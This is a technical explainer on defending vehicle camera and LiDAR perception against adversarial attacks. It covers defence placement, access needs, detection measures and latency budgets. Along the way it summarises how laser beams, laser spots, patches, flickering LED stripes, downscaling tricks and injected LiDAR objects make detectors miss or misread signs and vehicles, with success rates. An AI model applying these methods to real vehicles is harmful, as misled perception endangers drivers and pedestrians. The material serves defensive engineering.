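# Adding input-level defences to a vehicle's perception network: how much delay is acceptable and whether they work beyond traffic signs

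## What an input-level defence does in a car's camera pipeline

An input-level defence is a component that checks or repairs a sensor image before or while a car's perception network processes it. This neural network finds and names objects in the car's sensor data, such as other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. In well-documented attacks, a suitable sticker on a road sign, or a laser pointer shone at it, can make the network misname the sign or miss it entirely. Engineers can respond by retraining the network on examples of the attack. An input-level defence instead deals with the image and leaves the network's weights unchanged, which suits a carmaker that bought its network from a supplier and cannot retrain it. Researchers call these defences plug-and-play, although some still need the network's outputs or its gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights).

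An input-level defence adds delay, since the car may have to wait for the check before it can act. It is also unclear how well these defences work beyond traffic signs, because researchers have tuned several of them on signs, while a car has to recognise lorries and children too. Signs were a natural place to start, since camera-based sign recognition is common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports direct evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023.

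### One frame, from the sensor to the brakes

In this example, a car has one forward camera that records 30 frames a second, so the time between frames (the frame interval) is 33.3 ms. The car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stop sign after dark, and someone has aimed a bright laser beam across the sign.

Light from the sign passes through the lens to the image sensor, a grid of photosensitive elements that cannot tell colours apart. Tiny filters over the elements make it possible to record colour: in the common Bayer pattern, each block of four elements has one red, one blue and two green filters. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a typical vehicle. The sensor often reads its elements line by line, converts the values to numbers, and may merge several exposures so that headlights and dark kerbs both stay visible. The data then travel over a cable to the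 image signal processor. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the processor's usual order of steps: subtract the sensor's black level, replace defective pixels, reconstruct full colour at every pixel, correct the colours, and reduce the wide range of brightness to what an ordinary image can hold. Many processors also scale, crop or compress the result. None of these steps would be expected to remove the laser beam, because it is real light from the scene and covers far more of the image than an occasional dead pixel.

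The finished image goes to an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and labels it. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, are fast, while two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, are usually more accurate. In some systems, a separate classifier identifies the sign from a cropped image. A tracker then links the boxes across successive frames, a planner decides that the car must stop at the line, and a controller applies the brakes. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that there is little or no human oversight between these stages, so an error in perception can affect how the car drives.

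With the beam on the sign, the network can make two kinds of error. It may find the sign but misread it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review of such attacks, cites a sticker method called RP2 that can make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Or the detector may draw no box around the sign, so the planner gets no sign to stop for. Researchers call an attack that aims for this a hiding attack.

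A detector can miss a stop sign in one frame without the car running it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed attack signs by the roadside, recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each range, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The five attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases on average, yet the simulated car never ran it in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best at long range and poorly close up. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake, and at 15 to 20 m one of the detectors still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the car was tracking the sign in time to stop. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The earlier lack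 of violations therefore reflects the limits of the older attacks more than the safety of the car.

Results on production cars were similar. The 2024 tests used four commercial models at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and hiding attack, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked on every run, both against the same model's stop-sign function. Three of the four cars stored a sign once they detected it and kept it until they passed its position, even when the researchers hid it for 60 seconds. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it succeeds whenever the car might otherwise detect the sign, so a defence that restores detection in only some frames could be enough. The same storage makes it easier to plant a fake sign, because the car keeps a single false detection.

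### How attackers alter the image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The earliest ones changed individual pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. To use these on a car, an attacker needs access to the image after the lens, for instance on the cable between camera and processor. Kühr and colleagues list such an attack.

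Most work on attacks against driving systems now concerns changes to the scene itself. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected region that causes an error when it appears in view. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test in which two paper bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each shown photographs from four distances between 76 cm and 458 cm, were right in 6 of 16 cases. Light can also cause errors without anyone touching the sign. Researchers have used projectors, shadows, laser beams, clusters of laser spots, and flickering light that produces stripes across the image because the sensor reads it out line by line. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one such stripe attack that people cannot see.

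In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained network behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. The network then gives the answer the attacker chose. The trigger can be a sticker or a spot of laser light, so the same defence may encounter it, but the fault is in the network.

*Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2025), a survey, argues that defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks but lose it in the physical world, where attackers have more freedom to act covertly. For example, an attacker can shine a laser on a sign just before the camera captures it and leave no trace afterwards.

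### The two original laser attacks

In 2021, *Adversarial Laser Beam*, by Duan, Mao and colleagues, showed that a plain laser beam was enough to fool an image classifier. Simulated beams made ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, mislabel 95.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly without them. In physical tests with handheld laser pointers and a phone camera, the attack succeeded every time indoors, against a black background, on a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign. Outdoors, on a stop sign, it succeeded in 77.43% of cases. The attack worked partly because the classifier responded to the beam as an object in its own right. With simulated beams in one band of colours, the share of images with "candle" among the classifier's top five labels rose from 0.19% to 6.21%.

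In *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), Hu, Wang and colleagues replaced the beam with a group of small spots and attacked the same classifier. In simulation they fooled it on 75.8% to 87.7% of images, depending on the colour. Outdoors in daylight, again with a stop sign and phone photographs, the attack succeeded in 80.56% of cases head-on, 77.78% at 30 degrees and 41.67% at 45 degrees. All three rates are multiples of 1/36, which suggests a few dozen photographs per angle. If there were 36, the head-on and 30-degree results differ by one photograph. Hu and colleagues also say that earlier light attacks, including the beam, stop working in a well-lit daytime scene, which is why the car above is driving after dark.

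Both experiments tested a classifier on still photographs, without a detector to find the sign, tracking between frames or a camera in a moving car. Duan and colleagues name dynamic scenes as a weakness of their method. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this concern. It found that beams and spots lower object recognition accuracy even when their settings are not adjusted to the scene, and that they interfere with the fusion of camera data with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser. It is therefore plausible that a car could misread a sign in most frames as it approaches, which would be a more severe failure than either of the original experiments demonstrated.

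### Flagging, repairing and filtering

Some defences only flag abnormal images. *Laser Guard* (Chi and Msahli, 2025) estimates which part of an image a laser has lit and uses statistics of that region to decide whether the image is abnormal. The perception network runs as before, and the car needs a rule for handling a flagged frame, such as ignoring it, slowing down or relying on other sensors.

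Other defences repair the image before it reaches the network. They locate the suspicious region and cover it or fill it with something plausible. The car then has a usable frame and no alarm to interpret, but the repair can also remove information the network needs. PatchCleanser, for example, covers parts of the image with masks and compares the classifier's answers, and a mask big enough to cover a patch can also cover the digits of a speed limit. It works with any classifier and can certify an image, meaning it can prove that no patch up to a given size would change the answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, on German traffic signs with a normally trained classifier, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of test images.

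An optical filter acts before the camera captures an image. In *Laser Shield*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) put a polariser in the light path and rotate it to the angle that lets the least energy through. This blocks the laser light, whose waves vibrate largely in one direction, while letting much of the ordinary light pass.

Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the network. Engineers add attacked images to the training data, and the network learns to label them correctly. In the strict version, they use the most damaging images they can find at each training step. Duan and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive variant, retraining ResNet-50 with random beams on half of its training images. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.1% to 77.2%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 78.19% to 78.40%. That is a modest gain for a full training run on 16 graphics processors.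 Retraining can do better when it targets a narrower problem. Teaching the classifier to cope with masks raised the share of traffic signs that PatchCleanser certified to between 53.5% and 60.0%. In the test with the two paper bars, a retrained method got 12 of 16 photographs right. A team that cannot change the network's weights cannot achieve either result.

### The measures

The detection rate of a defence is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Even a low false alarm rate matters, because almost every frame a car records is clean. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate produces about 18 false alarms a minute. Some researchers report a single accuracy figure instead of these two rates. Solanki and colleagues, for example, report an accuracy of over 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, 90%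 accuracy could mean that the defence catches every attack but flags a fifth of the clean images, or that it raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of the attacks.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. In both laser papers, the aim was to cause any wrong label. The rate describes the network, so it does not translate directly into a figure for the defence. Suppose a beam fools the network in 77 of 100 photographs and the defence flags 70 of the 100. Between 7 and 30 photographs then fool the network without an alarm, depending on how many of the flagged photographs are ones that fooled it. The attack success rate per frame is also not the same as the share of approaches on which the car fails to stop, as the simulations above showed.

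Object detectors need another score, since they can miss an object or report one that is not there. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, a box being correct if it overlaps the true object by more than a set amount. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If engineers lower the confidence at which the detector reports a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole curve for one class of object, with $p(r)$ as the precision at recall $r$:

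$$\mathrm{AP} = 100\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

mAP is the mean AP over all classes. Many papers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100; the two sign detectors that Wang, Xie and colleagues used to prepare their attacks had an mAP of 0.831 and 0.871, or 83.1 and 87.1. AP can also be used to check whether a repair harms detection on clean images.

Added delay is the extra time a defence puts between the capture of a frame and the perception result. Throughput is the number of frames the system can process per second, and a system with high throughput can still have a long delay. A defence that takes 50 ms per frame on one processor handles 20 frames a second, so it has to skip every third frame from a 30-frame camera. A second processor that takes alternate frames raises the capacity to 40 a second, but each result still arrives 50 ms late. If the defence runs in parallel with a perception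 network that needs 40 ms, and the car waits for both, the added delay is only 10 ms.

At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 m per second, or 46 cm per frame and 1.4 m per 100 ms of added delay. In filmed tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the YOLOv3 detector found an unattacked stop sign in every frame out to 20 m and in 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 m. If the car's detector performs about as well, and braking has to begin about 15 m from the sign, the car has about 22 frames, or 0.7 seconds, to find the sign, deal with the laser beam and start to brake.

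## Choosing where the defence sits and what access it needs

Everything between the camera and the brakes has to fit into those 0.7 seconds, so an engineer adding a defence has to decide early where to put it. The position also limits which attacks the defence can catch. For example, a defence that works on the detector's bounding boxes can't help when an attack leaves a sign without a box.

### From the lens to the LiDAR

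A polariser such as the one Zhang and colleagues built acts before the sensor records anything, so it works with any network. However, it doesn't remove stickers, printed patches, shadows or the effect of ordinary LED light from the image. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) timed flickering LEDs to the camera and the moving car, creating stripes that made the recognition system give a wrong answer in up to 94% of frames. A polariser would dim these stripes without removing them. Changing how the sensor reads out its lines could help, and Kühr and colleagues list a randomised readout among the proposed countermeasures. Adding a polariser or changing the readout means new camera hardware. Kühr and colleagues found no papers purely about defending the sensor among the 42 security papers they reviewed in 2024.

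A software check on the full frame, just before the object detector, covers more kinds of attack, because stickers, projections and laser beams all show up in the image. It can also counter a hiding attack, since it runs before the detector has missed anything. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on images with digitally inserted patches that hide people from 11 detectors. The average precision for people was 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with NutNet, which uses a generative model (a network that learns to produce data) to locate regions unlike those in normal images. However, a defence in this position has to process the whole scene, including every billboard that might look suspicious.

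If the car has a separate sign classifier, the defence can check the cropped sign instead of the full frame. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels has about 1/500 of the pixels of a 1920 by 1080 frame, so a slow method may become fast enough to use. More methods are also available, as most patch defences were for classifiers when *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reviewed them. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), for example, proposes inpainting, which fills in the affected part of the image, to defend signs against patches of light. A check on crops can catch a misread sign or a fake one, because the detector draws a box around either and so produces a crop. In a hiding attack the detector draws no box, so the check never runs. A one-stage detector, which finds and names the sign in a single pass, also produces no crop unless the engineers add that step.

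A defence can also run beside the network, where the attacks it catches depend on whether it reads the full frame, the network's output or another sensor. For instance, a map that lists a stop sign at a junction can expose an attack that hides the sign from the network without leaving a visible trace in the image. Such cross-checks fail when the map is out of date, and an attacker may also be able to deceive the second sensor.

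A defence on the LiDAR point cloud, the set of 3D positions that the sensor measures, protects the detection of solid objects. It does not help against the laser beam on the stop sign, which leaves the sign's shape unchanged. Some attacks on LiDAR add points by placing objects in the scene. Others send false reflections to the sensor to forge a vehicle that does not exist, which is the threat that *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) addresses. In tests with moving vehicles, the attack in *You Can't See Me* instead removed 90% of an obstacle's points, with a success rate of 92.7%. A defence that deletes suspicious points can help against added objects, but it cannot restore missing points.

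### Removing an attacker's points from the LiDAR data

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against objects that hide a vehicle ahead from the detector. The attacker might put a 3D-printed shape on the roof of a parked car, or cardboard or hovering drones near it. The extra points lead the detector to miss the car, although the car's own points are still in the data. Attackers can use almost any object, but ordinary vehicles vary much less in shape, so the defence looks for the vehicle and deletes the points that do not belong to it.

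The software first removes the road surface, groups the remaining points in a zone ahead of the car into clusters, and picks the cluster most like a vehicle. If the detector has reported no vehicle there, the cluster counts as suspicious. A generative model then estimates the surface of the hidden vehicle. It describes the surface with 512 points if the cluster has more than 256, and with 128 otherwise. The coarser version is there because a distant car returns few points, and the detailed one then sometimes invents surface outside the car. For each point $p_i$ in the cluster, the defence calculates the squared distance to the nearest point on the estimated surface $P_v$:

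$$d_i=\min_{p_j\in P_v}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert_2^2$$

It deletes every point for which $d_i$ exceeds a threshold $T$ and passes the cleaned cloud to the detector. If $T$ is too low, the defence deletes parts of the vehicle, and if it is too high, the attacker's points stay. The researchers trained the model on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, with adversarial objects inserted. They alternated between adjusting the model and $T$, and arrived at $T = 0.08$. If the coordinates are in metres, that allows a point to lie up to about 28 cm from the surface.

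The defence needs neither the detector's weights nor its gradients, and it worked with two different detectors, PIXOR and PointPillars. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe it as sitting between the sensor and the perception network. However, its trigger depends on the detector having missed a vehicle, so it needs the detector's output, and the detector has to process the raw point cloud first and the cleaned one afterwards.

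Their detection rate, which is stricter than the usual one, is the share of attacked frames in which the system finds the hidden vehicle. It was between 88.3% and 95.0% across four attacks and four distance ranges from 10 to 50 m, with 60 frames for each combination. An earlier defence that searches for the adversarial points step by step reached 75.0% to 88.3% and took 2.1 to 3.2 seconds per frame. When the researchers trained the model on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, it found 86.7% to 91.7% of the vehicles. Training it on randomly generated clusters instead of real attacks gave 71.6% to 90.0%, with the lowest rates at 40 to 50 m.

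Road tests with a roof-mounted LiDAR and a parked saloon car gave success rates of 86.7% to 93.3%. Each case had only 30 frames, so one frame changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points. The rate was 93.3% for an SUV but 80.0% for a van, although the training data for this test included both types. Detecting pedestrians required a new set of training examples, after which the success rate was 88.9%. A carmaker would therefore need to train and test the model for each kind of object it wants to protect.

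In simulation, a bus shelter caused the most false alarms, with a non-existent vehicle detected in 2.1% of frames. The simulated car started 35 m away and drove at 25 km/h, so at ten LiDAR scans a second, a false vehicle would appear in about one frame per approach. A tracker that requires several consecutive detections would probably discard it.

On a workstation graphics processor, the defence and PIXOR together took 54 to 58 ms per frame. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, they took 120 ms, and the defence with PointPillars took 90 ms. The researchers consider this fast enough for real-time use, but at ten scans a second a new scan arrives every 100 ms, so the PIXOR version would fall behind if the defence had to clean every scan. One road test, with another vehicle passing, has a runtime of 442 ms, about ten times that of the other road tests, and the researchers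 do not explain why. It may be a misprint for 44 ms, but a carmaker would want to repeat the measurement.

### What "plug-and-play" can mean

Yang's *Adversarial robustness analysis of LiDAR-included models in autonomous driving* calls a LiDAR defence based on how smoothly the points lie "plug-and-play", but the term is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the defence needs from the perception network.

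Ad-YOLO is not an input-level defence, because it retrains the detector to recognise patches. Some defences leave the original weights unchanged but still need access to the network's internals. IBD-PSC uses the weights to make altered copies of the network, and ADAV needs the gradients. A carmaker that has only a compiled version of a supplier's network may be unable to use either.

Other defences need only the network's outputs, but engineers should check which outputs the supplier provides and whether the network accepts extra inputs. The LiDAR defence needs the final boxes and a way to submit the cleaned cloud for a second run. PatchCleanser needs the classifier's predictions for many masked copies of each image. *Fight Fire with Fire* describes a defence that inserts small patches, called canaries, into the image to probe for an attack, so it needs the detector's output for the altered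 image. A network hard-wired to the camera stream cannot support these image defences.

The polariser, laser detection from image statistics, and NutNet need nothing from the perception network, so they are the easiest to move to another car. However, they cannot determine whether a suspicious region affects the network's output, so a laser beam on a blank wall may set off the same alarm as one on a stop sign.

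Even a defence that needs no access may need training of its own, or at least calibration on images from the car's camera.

| Defence family | Access to the perception network | What engineers must train or calibrate |
|---|---|---|
| Optical filter (Laser Shield) | None, but the camera needs a new part | The search for the best filter angle |
| Laser detection from image statistics (Laser Guard) | None | Alarm threshold |
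| Finding and repairing patches with a second network (NutNet) | None | The second network and its threshold |
| Masking parts of the image (PatchCleanser) | Answers for masked copies | Mask size; retraining the classifier is optional |
| Inserting canary patches | Detector's response to altered images | The canary patches |
| Gradient-based check (ADAV) | Gradients | Alarm threshold |
| Comparing altered copies of the network (IBD-PSC) | Weights, to copy and alter | Alarm threshold |
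| LiDAR point removal | Detector's boxes and a second run | Generative model, distance threshold, and the point count that selects the coarse or detailed surface |
| Recognising patches inside the detector (Ad-YOLO) | Weights, to change | The detector itself |

### Running in series or in parallel

A defence that repairs images has to finish before the network can start. If the repair takes 60 ms and the network 40 ms, the result arrives after 100 ms. A defence that only flags images can run in parallel with the network. If its check also takes 60 ms, the car can wait for it and act after 60 ms, or act on the network's result after 40 ms and withdraw that result if an alarm comes 20 ms later. These parallel times assume that the check and the network do not compete for the same processor.

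Acting early on a misread sign does little harm if the correction comes soon enough, since at 50 km/h the car travels only 28 cm in 20 ms. Undoing the result is harder, because by the time the alarm arrives, the tracker may have linked the false sign to boxes in earlier frames. The 2024 tests showed that some production cars also store a sign until they have passed it, so a withdrawn result must be deleted there too. The tracker therefore has to record which frames produced each stored object, so that an alarm about one frame removes the right sign.

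Parallel operation is less useful against a hiding attack, because there is no detection to withdraw. The alarm signals that the frame is unreliable, but not whether it contains a stop sign, a lorry or nothing. To recover the object, the system has to repair the data and run the network again.

The LiDAR defence does this only for suspicious frames. Ordinary frames skip the generative model and the second run, so most of the delay falls on the frames where a vehicle may be hidden. Engineers should base the delay budget on those frames rather than on the average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that roadside billboards, snow and fog can also produce suspicious clusters. The delay may therefore grow in bad weather, when the car already has less grip.

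### Faults that appear after installation

A defence that did well in published tests can fail in a car because the images it receives there differ from those its developers used, often in resolution. Zheng and colleagues used 416 by 416 pixels for all 94,000 images in their test set. If a car shrinks a 1920-pixel-wide frame to that width, a sign 40 pixels wide ends up about 9 pixels wide. The defence may then work on nearby signs and miss distant ones, so engineers should measure the detection rate separately at each distance.

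Converting coordinates between the two sizes can also go wrong. A 1920 by 1080 frame scaled to a width of 416 is only 234 pixels high, so the software adds 91 rows above and 91 below to make it square. If the defence locates a patch in the square image and the software doesn't subtract the rows added above when converting back, the repair lands about 420 pixels too low in the original frame, covering the road and leaving the patch in place. This fault shows up as a drop in performance on clean images with no improvement under attack.

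The defence should also receive the image scaled in the same way as the network's input. Kühr and colleagues describe attacks that hide content in an image so that it appears only when software scales the image down. A check on the full-size frame could therefore miss content that the network receives.

The way a camera or detector handles colour can also cause faults. Many car cameras replace some of the colour filters with clear ones, so they record less colour than the phones and consumer cameras that researchers often use. A laser detector that relies on strong green may then miss beams or react to traffic lights. Converting to greyscale can have a similar effect, because the usual formula gives blue a weight of only 0.114. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of tracking a laser's strength as their polariser turned. In one scene, the greyscale measure had a mean squared error of 0.291,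 against 0.002 for a measure that weighted the three colours equally. Testing with red, green and blue lasers separately would reveal faults like this that an overall detection rate can hide.

Exposure is harder to control because the camera adjusts it continuously, often using the processed image. A bright beam can make the camera darken the rest of the scene. A polariser blocks about half of unpolarised light, so at night the camera may use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects. If the software repairs the image before the exposure control reads it, the repair can also change the next frame's brightness. These problems typically show up as false alarms that cluster at dusk or at tunnel exits, and as brightness that swings from frame to frame. In filmed tests by Zheng and colleagues, defences did better as the light grew stronger, so a threshold set in daylight may not suit night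 driving.

Finally, a repair can damage images that the network would have handled correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried three general image-repair methods on scenes where the laser had not fooled the classifier. Two of them preserved 88.9% of the correct answers, and the third, a diffusion model that redraws the image, preserved 83.4%. The whole set had only 27 laser scenes, so the losses amount to a few images. Repairs can also do harm under attack when the detector is already fairly robust. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the YOLOv7 detector's average precision on attacked images was 65.1 without a defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender, another defence based on a generative model. Engineers can check for damage to clean images before any attack test by running the same recordings with and without the defence.

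## Working out how much delay the car can afford

The car keeps moving while a defence checks an image, so engineers can convert any added delay into distance travelled. How much that distance matters depends on the car's speed, how far away it first detects the hazard, and the delay already in its system.

### What a millisecond costs

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ when a hazard comes into view, and $t$ seconds pass before the brakes take hold. The car covers a distance $vt$ in that time. It then slows at a steady rate $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so braking adds $v^2/(2a)$. The stopping distance is

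$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A defence that adds a delay $\Delta t$ lengthens the first term by $v\,\Delta t$ and doesn't change the second. With $v$ in metres per second, each extra millisecond adds $v/1000$ metres, which is 1.4 cm at 50 km/h and 2.8 cm at 100 km/h. A wet road doesn't change these figures, but it lengthens the braking distance and so leaves less distance for any added delay.

The table also gives the speed at which the car would hit an obstacle that it would only just have avoided without the added delay, $\sqrt{2av\,\Delta t}$. This assumes a deceleration of $a = 6.4$ m/s², which stops a car from 50 km/h in about 15 m.

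| Added delay | Extra distance at 50 km/h | Impact speed at 50 km/h | Extra distance at 100 km/h | Impact speed at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.07 m | 3 km/h | 0.14 m | 5 km/h |
| 25 ms | 0.35 m | 8 km/h | 0.69 m | 11 km/h |
| 60 ms | 0.83 m | 12 km/h | 1.67 m | 17 km/h |

An extra 35 cm of stopping distance at a stop sign puts the bumper slightly over the line. If the car is braking for a child, the same 35 cm means hitting the child at 8 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the second half of its braking distance.

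The time $t$ covers more than the perception network. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, split it into three parts for the low-speed driverless shuttles their company sells. The computer needs time to turn sensor data into a command, the vehicle's data bus takes about 1 ms to carry it, and the mechanical parts take about 19 ms to start reacting. At 5.6 m/s the shuttles need 4 m for braking alone. With the average computing delay of 164 ms they can avoid an object detected 5 m away, but with the worst delay of 740 ms they must detect it at least 8.3 m away.

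### Frames per second and total delay

A defence must process enough frames per second to keep up with the camera, and it must separately keep the total delay between capturing a frame and braking within a limit. Like the 50 ms defence described earlier, a check that takes 60 ms per frame on one processor is too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second, and it misses four of every nine frames.

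Running the check in overlapping stages solves this problem. Engineers could split the 60 ms check into two 30 ms halves and run each on its own processor. The first processor starts on a new frame every 33.3 ms while the second finishes the previous one, so the defence covers every frame. Each result still arrives 60 ms after its frame, and the car still travels 83 cm in that time at 50 km/h.

The shuttles overlap sensing, perception and planning. Yu and colleagues wanted ten commands a second, but their computer takes 164 ms per command, so it could not reach that rate if it finished each command before starting the next. With the stages overlapped, the slowest one sets the rate. Sensor data still passes through all three stages before the shuttle brakes, so their delays add up.

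### Where the 100 ms requirement comes from

Engineers often work to a requirement of under 100 ms of delay and at least ten frames a second. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derived this limit from human drivers because US regulators had asked for careful software testing without giving numbers.

A driver who expects an interruption takes about 600 ms to react, and one who does not takes 850 ms. To avoid an accident, a typical driver takes 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, 1.64 seconds to begin steering and 2.2 seconds to reach full braking. The fastest human action takes 100 to 150 ms, so a computer that needs less than 100 ms would react faster than any driver. Lin and colleagues add that this 100 ms limit agrees with published material from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, an online school that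 built a self-driving car. They derive the frame rate in the same way, because a car that must react within 100 ms should capture a frame at least that often.

The argument doesn't establish a physical limit, because it leaves out speed, distance and road surface. The two papers behind the 100 to 150 ms figure concern human-computer interaction and the speed of human vision, and a car that took 200 ms would still react faster than the drivers above. The limit also applies to recognising the scene and deciding what to do, so the brakes' response time must be added. *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the figure with the same reasoning.

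Lin and colleagues were stricter, arguing that the limit should hold for the 99.99th percentile of the delay, or even for the worst case, because an average hides the slow frames. In their tests, the software that locates the car on a map took 40.8 ms on average on an ordinary processor and 294.2 ms at the 99.99th percentile. At 30 frames a second, one frame in 10,000 occurs about every five and a half minutes. A defence with a low average delay but occasional slow frames would therefore fail their standard, even if it never dropped a frame.

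With specialised chips, the fastest system took 16.1 ms at the 99.99th percentile, which would leave about 84 ms of the 100 ms limit for a defence. But each camera had its own copy of the computing hardware, and no configuration stayed under 100 ms at 1440p resolution.

Two simulation studies from 2026 test how much delay is acceptable by delaying the car's commands until it drives badly. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed 91.65% to 100% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car completed at most 8.35% of routes and collided in at least 83% of runs. Each configuration had only 12 runs, so 91.65% means one run failed.

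*SWIFT* (2026) reports a similar decline over 660 runs per delay on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes. The driving score was 75.62 at 100 ms, 50.24 at 500 ms and 11.32 at 1,000 ms. The paper concludes that a car needs a delay of about 100 ms, but these three scores don't show how performance changes between 100 and 500 ms, where Weng and Yun found a sharp drop.

In both studies, the car also made decisions less often as the delay grew. At a delay of 200 ms, Weng and Yun's car made five decisions a second, so either the late commands or the low decision rate could have caused the crashes. The distinction matters for a defence because overlapping its processing stages with the rest of the system's can keep the decision rate high even as the delay grows. The studies support 100 ms as a cautious starting point for the whole system's delay, but they don't show that a car fails just above it.

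### Delays measured on vehicles

Many vehicles already exceed 100 ms even without a defence. Yu and colleagues' shuttles had covered over 200,000 miles by 2020, and their computing delay was never below 149 ms. Sensing accounted for almost half of that delay, mainly because of image processing before any network ran. An engineer who times only the network would therefore overestimate how much delay a defence can add.

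Zhao and colleagues recorded over 200 hours of driving by a fleet of test vehicles designed to drive without human supervision. Perception accounted for 74% of the computing delay, and most of that came from processing LiDAR data. The delay grew when obstacles were close and dense, and in several emergencies the vehicle had to brake hard because LiDAR perception was late. A defence that also slows down in busy scenes would add the most delay when perception is already slowest.

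*TriDrive* (2026) adds a driver-warning system to a car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In three drives, the median delay from camera frame to warning was between 83 and 138 ms, but the slowest 1% of warnings took at least 218 to 280 ms, depending on the drive. The system only warns the driver, so the figures are of little use for judging automatic braking, but they show how much longer than the median the slowest warnings can take on a small in-car computer.

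Some recent driving systems use one large model to plan the car's path, and these are much slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) speeds up two such models on a Jetson AGX Orin mounted in a vehicle, the type of computer on which the LiDAR defence took 90 to 120 ms. After the speed-up, the models still took 870 ms and 3.7 seconds on average. *FlashDrive* (2026) reaches 151.4 ms, but on a workstation graphics card.

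*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* shows why it matters where the measurement of delay starts. The 2026 study tested six driving models on a vehicle, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. DriveVA met the deadline on its median computing time with the vehicle parked, but every plan was late when the researchers measured from the exposure of the newest camera frame to the finished plan. Another model missed the deadline by 4 ms, so even a very fast defence would have made it later.

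The system in *SWIFT* avoids part of this problem by splitting the work. A fast path responds in 109.9 ms, using a picture of the surroundings that a slower process takes 941.5 ms to update. A 60 ms defence in the fast path would increase its delay by 55%. In the slower process, it would add only 6%, but an attacked image could still reach the fast path unchecked.

### A tolerable delay that depends on the scene

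A fixed limit on delay is the same on an empty road as at a crowded junction. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how much delay a car can tolerate in the scene around it. The model uses the position and speed of the car and of each nearby road user to predict where they will be, then searches for the longest delay that still avoids a collision.

The calculation starts from a reaction time made up of two parts. The first is the processing delay $l$. The second is the time that the tracker needs to confirm an object, because it waits for several detections before it accepts one. With a current delay of $l_0$ and $K$ frames for confirmation, the reaction time is

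$$t_r = l + K(l - l_0)$$

In the model, the car keeps the same acceleration during $t_r$ and then brakes at 4.9 m/s² or more. A delay is tolerable if the car uses at most 90% of the available distance and its final speed is at most 90% of the other road user's. The search starts at a delay of one second and shortens it in steps of 33 ms until both conditions hold. Each camera has to meet the shortest tolerable delay among the objects in its view, so its required frame rate is the reciprocal of that delay.

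The researchers set $K$ to 5, so each extra millisecond of $l$ lengthens the reaction time by 6 ms. They assume the car finishes one frame before starting the next, so a slow frame delays all the later detections the tracker needs. A defence with overlapping stages avoids most of this added delay because new frames keep arriving at the normal rate.

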